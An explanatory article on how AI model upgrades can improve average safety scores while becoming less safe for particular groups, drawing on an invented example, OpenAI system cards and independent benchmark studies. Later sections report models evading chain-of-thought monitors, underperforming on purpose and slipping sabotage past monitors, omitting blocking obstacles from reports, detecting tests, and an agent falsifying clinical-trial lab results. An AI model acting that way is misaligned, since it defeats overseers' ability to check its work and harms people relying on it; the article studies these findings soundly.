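# When a New AI Model Version Is Safer on Average but Less Safe for Some Groups

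## How a safety average can improve while one group's safety gets worse

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often release new versions, and each usually takes over the previous version's users. Before the switch, the developer tests the new version for safety and compares its scores with the old one's. The comparison tends to rely on an average over many test questions, which can improve while the new version becomes less safe for some users, such as teenagers or people who write in Amharic. A group that supplies 1% of the test questions has 1% of the weight in the average, so a modest gain for everyone else easily outweighs a large loss for that group. Anyone deciding whether to release such a version needs to know exactly what got better and what got worse.

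### From prompts to an unsafe rate

In a safety evaluation, testers give a model version a set of prompts and pass its responses to a grader, which judges each one against a written safety policy. The grader can be a person, but with thousands of responses it is usually another language model (a method called LLM-as-a-judge). The unsafe rate is the share of responses that break the policy. Many developers instead publish the share that don't. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a developer's report on safety tests of a released model), calls this metric "not_unsafe", and a score of 0.97 means an unsafe rate of 3%.

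*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) is a public example, a benchmark built for the industry consortium MLCommons. Its official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories that range from violent crimes to defamation. Some prompts ask for harmful material bluntly, while others use a pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. A panel of language models grades the replies, and the score is the share of replies that are unsafe. MLCommons converts the scores into grades from Poor to Excellent, one for each hazard and one overall. The overall grade is meant to help non-technical people make decisions such as whether to release a system.

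The grader judges the response, not the prompt, so a refusal to give bomb-making instructions counts as safe. Graders also make mistakes, and *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a test of seven automated graders on Chinese-language material, found that their reliability varied with the category of harm. An apparent loss in one category may therefore be a measurement error. OpenAI, for example, traced a low hate score for GPT-5.5 to translation requests that did not break its policy. At a minimum, both versions need the same graders and scoring criteria, as advised in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

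A test set is only a sample of what people might ask, so testers report a margin of error. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time over many valid repetitions. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% applies to the long series of ranges, not to any single one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula, which is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With this formula, a measured rate of 10% has a range of about 4% to 16% for 100 prompts and about 8% to 12% for 1,000.

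### Slices, gaps and flips

A slice is a part of the test set or of real use, such as a language or a category of harm, that testers score separately. Slicing is older than today's chatbots. *AutoSlicer* (2022), which presents a tool for engineers who maintain machine-learning systems, explains that figures for the whole test set can hide large deviations in a sub-population, and that a new version that performs poorly on a sensitive slice should not go into service.

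The average score is a weighted average of the slice scores, with stated weights such as each slice's share of use. The worst slice is the one with the highest unsafe rate in a given version, so it can change between versions. The gap is the worst slice's unsafe rate minus the best slice's.

Researchers have good reason to report average and worst-group figures side by side. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) described models that are highly accurate on average yet consistently fail on atypical groups. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), a model trained in the ordinary way was right 55% of the time on average and 8% of the time in its worst group, with a gap of more than 90 points between groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity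 Sets* (2025) explains that the worst-group figure indicates how a model would do if its users came overwhelmingly from the group it handles least well.

A regression is a slice that scores worse in the new version than in the old one. The word comes from the software industry, as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes, and is unrelated to statistical regression. A negative flip is a single test item that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the term for image classifiers, and it carries over easily to language models. In an example from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), a Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey.

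Many answers can flip even when the average does not change. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) retrained BERT, an early language model, changing only the random starting point. Its accuracy at recognising paraphrases was 86.03% both before and after, yet 4.17% of the items had flipped from right to wrong, so about as many must have flipped from wrong to right.

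### An invented upgrade

This example uses an invented upgrade so that the numbers can be exact. It has four slices that do not overlap, and users under 18 form one slice whatever language they write in. Low-resource languages, which include most languages of Africa and Asia, are those with little digitised text and few tools for building language technology.

| Slice | Share of use | Old unsafe rate | New unsafe rate | Change in unsafe responses per million conversations |
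|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking adults | 80% | 4% | 2% | −16,000 |
| Adults in other widely used languages | 15% | 6% | 4% | −3,000 |
| Adults in low-resource languages | 4% | 10% | 14% | +1,600 |
| Users under 18 | 1% | 5% | 8% | +300 |
| Average (weighted by use) | 100% | 4.55% | 2.84% | −17,100 |

The old average is 0.80 × 4 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 4.55%. The same sum with the new rates gives 2.84%, which is more than a third lower. But the rate for the worst slice, adults who write in low-resource languages, rises from 10% to 14%, and the gap between the worst and best slices doubles from 6 points (10 minus 4) to 12 (14 minus 2).

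In a million conversations with one scored response each, the upgrade reduces unsafe responses by 19,000 among adults who use English or other widely used languages. It adds 1,900 among minors and adults who use low-resource languages. The overall average reflects only the net drop of 17,100, even though any given response to a minor is now 60% more likely to be unsafe.

Counts like these make sense only if the rates come from ordinary use. OpenAI builds its published tests from deliberately difficult cases and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so they should not be multiplied by a number of conversations. A rate per response also doesn't show how many people are affected. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used a language model to grade the health conversations in the chat histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria,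 Brazil and Pakistan. Roughly one in five of these conversations were rated high-risk, but between 52% and 62% of users, depending on the country, had received at least one high-risk response.

Each group's rate also hides flips on individual prompts. Suppose that 1,000 of the test prompts are in low-resource languages, so that unsafe responses rise from 100 to 140. There could be 40 negative flips and no repairs, or 90 negative flips and 50 repairs. With 90 negative flips, Xie and colleagues would report a negative flip rate of 9%, because they divide by all 1,000 prompts, while Sheng and Lu would report 10%, because they divide by the 900 that the old version answered safely. Even English-speaking adults, whose rate halves, may get unsafe responses to prompts that the old version answered safely.

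### A wider gap, a worse worst slice and a regression

The invented upgrade widens the gap, makes the worst slice worse, and makes another slice (minors) worse. These are separate changes, though people tend to group them under a phrase like "it got less fair". Small changes to the numbers can produce one without another, and the average improves in every case below.

| | Old version | Every slice improves | Worst slice worsens, gap holds | Only minors lose |
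|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking adults | 4% | 1% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Adults in other widely used languages | 6% | 4% | 4.5% | 4% |
| Adults in low-resource languages | 10% | 9% | 10.2% | 8% |
| Users under 18 | 5% | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| **Average** | 4.55% | 1.80% | 4.49% | 3.39% |
| **Worst slice** | 10% | 9% | 10.2% | 8% |
| **Gap** | 6 points | 8 points | 6 points | 5 points |

Even when safety improves for every group, the gap between groups can widen. Here it grows from 6 points to 8 because English-speaking adults gain three points and adults who use low-resource languages gain one. Holding back the release would leave all four groups with a less safe model, including adults who use low-resource languages, on whose behalf one might object that the benefit went mostly to people who were already best served.

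The case in which the worst slice gets worse but the gap stays the same is somewhat contrived. English-speaking adults have both the best rate and 80% of the weight, so a large fall in the average nearly always means that their rate improved, which moves the best rate further from the worst. With a mix like this one, the gap will usually widen when the worst slice gets worse. It did not here because the best and worst slices both worsened by 0.2 points.

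If the worst slice's rate rises, at least one slice has become less safe, because whichever slice is worst in the new version had an old rate no higher than the old worst. But a slice can also become less safe without the worst rate rising. Where only minors become less safe, the average, the worst-slice rate and the gap all improve, even though the rate for minors rises from 5% to 7%, which is 200 more unsafe responses per million conversations. A reviewer with only those three figures would have no reason to look further. The worst slice can also differ between versions without the reviewer noticing. If the rate for low-resource languages had fallen to 6%, minors at 7% would have become the worst slice, and the worst-slice rate would have improved from 10% to 7%.

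A release rule has to be written for the specific event it is meant to prevent. A rule against wider gaps would block the version that is safer for everyone and approve the version that is less safe for minors. A limit on the worst slice's unsafe rate protects people from very high risk, but a slice can get considerably worse before it reaches the limit. The only adequate way to check that no group has become less safe is to compare each slice's old and new unsafe rates. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends worst-case statistics for risk assessment and regards a mean as insufficient on its own. A worst-case figure can also be insufficient, as in this example, where it can miss the decline in safety for minors.

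### Whose loss it is

All four slices in the invented upgrade are groups of people, and the people in the slice bear the loss. Testers also divide results by content, usually into categories of harm, and then the victims may never have used the chatbot. If a new version becomes easier to talk into defamation, it harms the person defamed, while a regression on self-harm mainly harms the user. A category's share of use is a poor guide to the size of such losses, since a single response that helps someone make a chemical weapon could hurt a great many people. Some content is harmful only for certain audiences. For example, Ghosh and colleagues class sexual content as a "contextual" hazard, which an adult service may want and a children's app must exclude.

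Safety results can be broken down by situation, and each situation can involve many kinds of people and content. A model that becomes less safe in long conversations puts people who confide in it at length at greater risk. In agent tasks, where the model acts through tools such as a browser or an email account, the risk is to people whose accounts and files it can reach. OpenAI scores harm categories, under-18 standards and long simulated conversations separately. The self-harm score of its August 2026 model held steady on the standard test but fell significantly in the long conversations.

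A model can also score well on a topic while giving unsafe answers to some of the people who ask about it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had their grader score each health conversation twice, once in isolation and once with what the user had revealed in earlier chats. About one in four of the conversations that looked safe in isolation turned out to be unsafe for the person asking. Fitness questions went from being among the safest topics to among the riskiest, because advice to fast does little harm to a healthy adult but may be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder.

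## What developers' own documents record about upgrades

Some real upgrades resemble the invented one, and developers document some of these in their system cards. The card OpenAI published on August 6, 2026 is especially useful because it lists the scores of four earlier versions beside those of the two new ones. The new versions were GPT-5.6 Sol, for ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers, and GPT-5.6 Luna, for people on the free and Go plans. Both replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI had already updated in May and June.

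### The August 2026 update of ChatGPT

OpenAI's main content-safety test, Production Benchmarks, covers eight categories of harm using difficult conversations like those in real use. The company introduced it because recent models scored close to the maximum on an older, easier test, and built it around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. OpenAI runs the test without system-level safeguards, so the scores measure the model alone, not the whole product. It uses the model's lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for the vast majority of use. Higher scores are better in all the tables below.

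| Version | Violent illicit behavior | Nonviolent illicit behavior | Extremism | Hate | Self-harm | Gore | Sexual | Sexual, involving minors | **Unweighted mean** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.888 | 0.872 | 0.900 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.913 | 0.957 | 0.925 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.604 | 0.836 | 0.829 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | 0.959 | 0.984 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.797 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.942 |
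| GPT-5.5 Instant, June | 0.967 | 0.987 | 0.943 | 0.965 | 0.937 | 0.827 | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.942 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.959 | 0.997 | 0.906 | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.765 | 0.914 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.925 | 0.965 | 0.932 | 0.865 | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.947 |

OpenAI does not publish an average. The last column shows one calculated separately, which gives each category the same weight regardless of its share of use.

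From GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol, the mean score rises from 0.900 to 0.922, but the score for gore, the lowest category for both models, falls from 0.812 to 0.765. The average unsafe rate therefore falls from about 10% to 8%, while the rate for gore rises from about 19% to 24%. Scores for extremism and hate also fall, and scores for the other five categories rise.

But three versions came between these two in ChatGPT, and progress was uneven. The first GPT-5.5 Instant was worse than its predecessor on average and much worse on gore (0.604), and the May and June updates more than made up the loss. In August, Sol replaced the June update for paying users. Its mean is slightly lower (0.922 against 0.942), and it scores lower in six of the eight categories, including gore. Free users got Luna, which has the highest mean and the best gore score of the six versions, though it scores slightly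 lower than the June update on violent illicit behavior, extremism and self-harm.

Whether Sol counts as progress depends on which earlier version it is compared with. For a release decision, the natural comparison is with the version users would otherwise keep. A comparison with an older version is still worth publishing, because small losses over several successive releases can add up to a large one even if each is too small to stand out.

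OpenAI compared Sol with the June update and found no statistically significant differences except in gore and sexual content, where Sol scored worse. It uses an extra safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic material from reaching users, and it restricts both sexual content and gore for users it believes may be under 18. It gives no specific reason for accepting a lower gore score for adults. The safeguards may well work, but OpenAI did not publish these scores with the safeguards switched on, so readers cannot check their effect.

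Both new models also scored lower than the June update in all four categories of a test that combines text with images. The largest drop was in extremism, from 0.982 to 0.950 for Sol and 0.930 for Luna. OpenAI considers Sol's changes statistically insignificant and calls Luna's drop in extremism a minor regression of "low statistical significance". Together, the eight declines suggest a real decline more strongly than any one of them does, but less strongly than eight independent results would, because both models faced the same prompts.

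### Self-harm in long conversations

OpenAI has separate tests for how its models treat people in distress. It published an early set of these tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), after an update it worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%.

The August 2026 card includes a more demanding version, in which a realistic but adversarial simulated user talks with the model at length, and the conversation develops depending on the model's replies. This version grades every response, whereas OpenAI's standard test grades only the last response in a fixed dialogue.

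| Simulated conversations | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.816 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm, down from 0.967 for the June update, so the share of unsafe replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI calls the drop a statistically significant regression, though the standard self-harm score barely moved (0.937 to 0.934). Here too, Sol is still an improvement over the older baseline, GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored 0.816.

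OpenAI released Sol anyway, explaining that online experiments, which compare versions in live use, had found no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

Both results could be right. Most live conversations are ordinary, and few users press a chatbot for harmful replies over many turns. ChatGPT also has safeguards that OpenAI leaves out of its tests. But an unsafe reply could do the most damage in a long conversation about self-harm, and an experiment on general traffic may include very few such conversations. OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations in its experiments or the smallest increase they could have detected, so it is hard to know how reassuring the result is.

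Releasing Sol also had benefits that users would have missed if OpenAI had kept GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI presented the update as a more capable model with wider access. On HealthBench Professional, which tests how well a model handles clinicians' questions, Sol scored 54.0 out of 100, compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Its rate of factual errors was also roughly 60% lower on three sets of difficult prompts, one of which consists of medical, legal and financial questions.

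### Teenagers gained in August and lost in October

OpenAI first published dedicated tests for users under 18 in the August card. They apply stricter standards than the adult tests and again use hard cases. "Emotional reliance" covers behavior such as presenting the chatbot as a substitute for real relationships, and "age-restricted" covers goods, services and dangerous challenges.

| Under-18 tests | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
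|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

For teenagers, Sol clearly improved in the two weakest categories and got slightly worse only in emotional reliance. This is roughly the reverse of the invented upgrade, which is safer for most adults but less safe for minors. Sol's gore score fell on the general test but rose on the one for minors.

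OpenAI's commentary on these scores is confusing. It mentions gains in two categories and then says that it observed no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. But the rise from 0.635 to 0.808 on eating disorders would pass the usual test of significance if each version had more than about 50 independent conversations. The test probably had more than that, because two of the GPT-5.5 versions scored 0.635 and 0.637, a difference of 0.002, and one response in a test of 50 would change the score by 0.020. OpenAI may have generated several responses to each prompt, in which case they wouldn't be independent, or it may have meant only that none of the declines was significant.

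The emotional reliance score fell slightly in August. It fell much further with the next generation, according to press coverage of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October 7 update. GPT-6 Sol reportedly scored 0.770, down from GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.921, so the unsafe rate on these hard cases nearly tripled, from 7.9% to 23%. On sexual content, GPT-6 Luna reportedly scored 0.904, down from GPT-5.6 Luna's 0.984, so its unsafe rate was six times as high. The Luna figure may be out of date, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 29 addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card.

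Both losses were in categories that had looked strong. Sexual content had been Luna's best under-18 category in August, and both models had scored above 0.9 on emotional reliance. GPT-6 Sol's reported score for emotional reliance is lower than any of GPT-5.6 Sol's six under-18 scores. A reviewer who focused on the previous version's lowest-scoring category would have been checking eating disorders instead.

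Teenagers also have less choice than they used to about which protections they get. On August 18, OpenAI began automatically moving users into a separate teen version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). The child safety group Common Sense Media tested that version and rated it an unacceptable risk, with failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). The rating does not confirm the October regressions, because Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026) appeared on the day of the update, so the testing must have come earlier. It does suggest that guardrails around a model can fall short even when the model's own scores have improved.

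### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of a clean result

An upgrade does not have to make any kind of content less safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reports that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every category of the Production Benchmarks. Astra also did better in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities. In the image test, Astra did worse only in hate, and the difference was not statistically significant.

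A model can get a better safety score by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. OpenAI checked for this and found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer legitimate ones. Astra was also harder to hijack through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. It withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

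However, Astra did become harder for people to monitor, a change that content scores don't measure. OpenAI watches for misbehavior partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. Astra has more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

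OpenAI argued for releasing Astra on the grounds that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitors. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The company also extended its monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools. This response is reasonable, but it relies partly on the kind of monitoring that Astra is better at evading. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

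Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions in response. A single failure by a model this capable can do far more harm than the same failure by its predecessor, so the total risk may not have fallen even if the unsafe rate did.

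OpenAI announced the next major version, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November 2026 and reported that the models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, but a business that builds its own agent on the same model would need to add its own instructions.

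OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, any of its test scores can improve from one version to the next without any change in how it responds to real users.

### What the tables leave out

The August card has no safety scores by language. In the invented upgrade, a developer with the same set of tests would notice the loss for minors, because OpenAI tests under-18 standards separately, but could easily miss the larger loss for adults who write in low-resource languages. The tests also do not cover combinations of groups, so a model could become less safe for teenagers who write in Hindi with little change in any published score.

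Even for the slices that OpenAI does test, scores are hard to track from card to card. The company warns that its policies, graders and test sets change, and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. For its main metric, graders checked only the model's output for rule violations in August 2026, but in September, for Astra, they also checked the model's actions. OpenAI also specified that it ran Astra's under-18 tests with its under-18 protections in place, a detail missing from the August card. It has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models get nearly everything right on them, and it revised Astra's health scores less than three weeks after publication because it had set up the test incorrectly.

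OpenAI prints results for several versions side by side, which avoids some of these problems, but a version's name can be ambiguous. In August, two models were called GPT-5.6 Sol, the new one in ChatGPT and a July version still used in Codex. The Astra card's opening summary compares Astra with "GPT-5.6 Sol" without specifying the month.

The choice of prompts can also favor the new version. If testers collect prompts that existing models got wrong, those models will do badly on them, and a new model may look better only because the prompts weren't chosen for its mistakes. OpenAI says it expected earlier models to score lower on one of Astra's jailbreak tests because attackers had written the prompts to defeat those models. Jailbreak tests measure resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The same effect may inflate gains on the Production Benchmarks, which also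 started from the failures of existing models. A regression on such a test is more worrying because the new version did worse even though the prompts may have favored it.

OpenAI does not give the number of conversations behind its August content scores, but the scores can be used to work out a minimum. All six extremism scores in the first table are 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906. The smallest test that could produce these three values has 53 conversations, with 50, 49 or 48 safe responses. By the same reasoning, the smallest test that fits the hate scores has 57. The real tests could be larger, for example if OpenAI sampled each conversation more than once. But if these sizes are right, Sol's decline on extremism from the June update is a difference of two conversations, and the card could also have reported a much more serious loss as no significant difference.

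## What independent comparisons of model versions have found

OpenAI chooses its own tests and often changes them between cards. Several outside researchers have given successive versions the same test. Most report an attack success rate, which is the unsafe rate on prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. Like the scores on OpenAI's hard cases, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they allow a comparison between versions.

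To detect the pattern in the invented upgrade, where the average improves but the worst slice gets worse, a study must score both versions on each slice, with enough prompts per slice to rule out chance. Few studies meet both conditions, and some of the best evidence concerns a different outcome, in which results improve for every group but much less for some.

### Gains in every language, with a wider gap

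*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that read both images and text. The benchmark has 100,440 harmful image-question pairs in ten languages. In about half, the harmful content is in the text, such as a request for malware next to a picture of an office. In the rest, it is in the image, and the question looks innocent.

With GPT-5 as the grader, the average attack success rate fell from 53.8% for Qwen2-VL to 46.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and 31.3% for Qwen3-VL. A second grader, Qwen-Guard, also found large improvements:

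| Unsafe rate (Qwen-Guard) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, English and Chinese | 68.0% | 48.8% | 21.0% |
| Harmful text, eight other languages | 71.9% | 56.7% | 33.7% |
| Harmful image, English and Chinese | 46.5% | 39.7% | 27.2% |
| Harmful image, eight other languages | 40.6% | 39.0% | 29.5% |

On harmful text, the rate fell by more than half for the eight other languages and by more than two-thirds for English and Chinese, so the difference between the two groups more than tripled, from 3.8 points to 12.7. By GPT-5's grades, the difference grew even more, from 2.5 points to 11.9.

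Whether the gap widened still depends on which groups are compared. Across all four rows of the table, the gap between the worst and best rates shrank from 31 points to 13, because the worst row had the most room to improve. A release rule that limits the gap would have to specify those groups.

Shi and colleagues report that the overall rate fell in all ten languages, so on their evidence no language became less safe. But they give rates by language for only one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. Its rates on harmful text were 77.2% in Finnish, 68.7% in Arabic and French, 67.7% in Japanese, 66.2% in German, 64.6% in Norwegian, 63.4% in Chinese, 61.1% in Spanish, 60.5% in English and 58.7% in Russian. The model did better in Russian than in English and far worse in Finnish, so an average for the eight languages could easily hide a loss in one of them on one type of prompt.

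The group averages include one possible regression, but it depends on the grader. GPT-5's grades showed the rate for harmful images in the eight other languages rising from 35.9% to 37.4% between Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, while Qwen-Guard's showed a small fall.

A side test of bigger models showed a larger loss. Between Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Qwen3-VL-32B, the rate for harmful text fell from 23.7% to 14.3% in English and Chinese but rose from 26.5% to 34.7% in the other languages. The benchmark gives each language the same weight, so the overall rate also got worse, from 23.6% to 27.0%. But a service with more than about 55% of its use in English and Chinese would have had a better average rate, even though the rate in the other languages got worse. This is weak evidence about upgrades, because the newer model is less than half the size of the older one and the rates appear to come from only 150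 pairs for each language and type of harm.

Model size also complicates the main comparison. The Qwen2-VL figures average two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and the Qwen3-VL figures average three, with 2, 4 and 8 billion. Within Qwen2.5-VL, the smaller model had a rate of 54.8% and the larger one 38.2%, so the choice of sizes can change a generation's average considerably.

The languages also limit what the study can establish. The "non-high-resource" group includes French, German, Japanese and Spanish, which have plenty of digitised text, and the benchmark includes no language with as little as Amharic. Shi and colleagues translated the prompts from English, so they may have missed culture-specific risks. Both graders agreed with human judges less often in Norwegian and Finnish than in English.

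A model can also have a low rate of unsafe answers because it is incompetent. In one example, a model misread the Arabic text in an image and gave an irrelevant answer, which counted as safe. A successor that reads Arabic better might answer the harmful request.

### Upgrades that made the average worse

Some upgrades are less safe overall, which is visible without breaking the results down by group. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents cheat to meet a performance target. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 simulated workplace tasks. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the lab results of 25 others so they would pass screening.

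Each task comes in two wordings, one that demands the result and one that only makes it desirable, which gives up to 80 runs per version. Four language models grade each run for severity, and the misconduct rate is the share of runs that they rate as intentional violations. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors:

| Model family | Old version | New version | Change in points (95% interval) |
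|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen3-30B to Qwen3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2-0905 to K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
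| MiniMax-M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen3-Max to Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

The rate fell in five families and rose in four. Of these nine changes, only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than chance would produce, although the average severity score clearly fell for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. With 40 tasks, the test can detect only large changes.

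Li and colleagues do not break down the old versions' results by type of task, so their study can't show whether results got worse on any type of task while the average improved. The new models' results do show that an overall rate can hide large differences between tasks. In two tasks that both involved checking experimental data against statistical thresholds, the new models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal, according to grades that no human checked.

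In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 prompts to four models and later to their successors. Professional red teamers, who try to make models misbehave, wrote the prompts, half text-only and half with an image. Human graders gave 82,256 ratings of how harmful the replies were, and the paper reported results for subsets of the data.

| Attack success rate | With image | Text only | Overall |
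|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 9% to 27% | 30% to 26% | 19% to 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 5% to 19% | 12% to 20% | 9% to 19% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 61% to 50% | 63% to 60% | 62% to 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 47% to 35% | 31% to 33% | 39% to 34% |

The GPT result is the reverse of the invented upgrade, because the average got worse while the worst slice's unsafe rate fell from 30% to 27%. The gap between the slices shrank from 21 points to 1, mainly because the safer slice's unsafe rate tripled. A reviewer who saw only the worst-slice rate and the gap would have thought safety had improved.

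Qwen improved both on average and on its worst slice, but its text-only rate fell by 2 points, a very small regression.

These figures need caution because the paper's main text and appendix disagree. For GPT-4o, the main text gives rates of 7% with images and 4% for text only, while the appendix, the source of the table above, gives 9% and 30%. With the lower figures, the GPT regression would be much larger, and Qwen's overall rate would hardly have changed. The number of raters also fell from 17 to 12 between the two rounds. All prompts were in US English.

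The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often than their predecessors. Fewer refusals can make a model more useful, but here they came with more harmful replies.

### A better average with a worse worst slice

The invented upgrade may have a real counterpart in Google's Gemma models. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) attacked four generations with an automated search that mutates and recombines attacks, keeping the most successful one for each combination of strategy, disguise and category of harm. Mitra ran the search three times against each model, and a small language model judged whether the replies were harmful.

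| Attack success rate | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Harassment | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| General harm | 26.4% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Illegal activity | 9.3% | 21.3% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
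| **Overall** | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

In every run, Gemma 3 was less safe overall than the versions before and after it. But with three runs per model, the results of two equally safe models would fail to overlap one time in ten by chance, so Mitra does not claim statistical significance.

For someone moving straight from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4, the average improves from 19.0% to 12.3%, but the worst category rises from 47.2% to 52.8%. That increase could easily be chance, since Gemma 2's three runs on cybercrime gave 11.1%, 50.0% and 80.6%.

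The increase in misinformation between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 is more convincing, because both models' results varied little from run to run. Gemma 4 only partly reversed it. Misinformation had ranked fourth of seven categories for Gemma 2, so this problem, like the October losses for teenagers, arose outside the old version's worst category.

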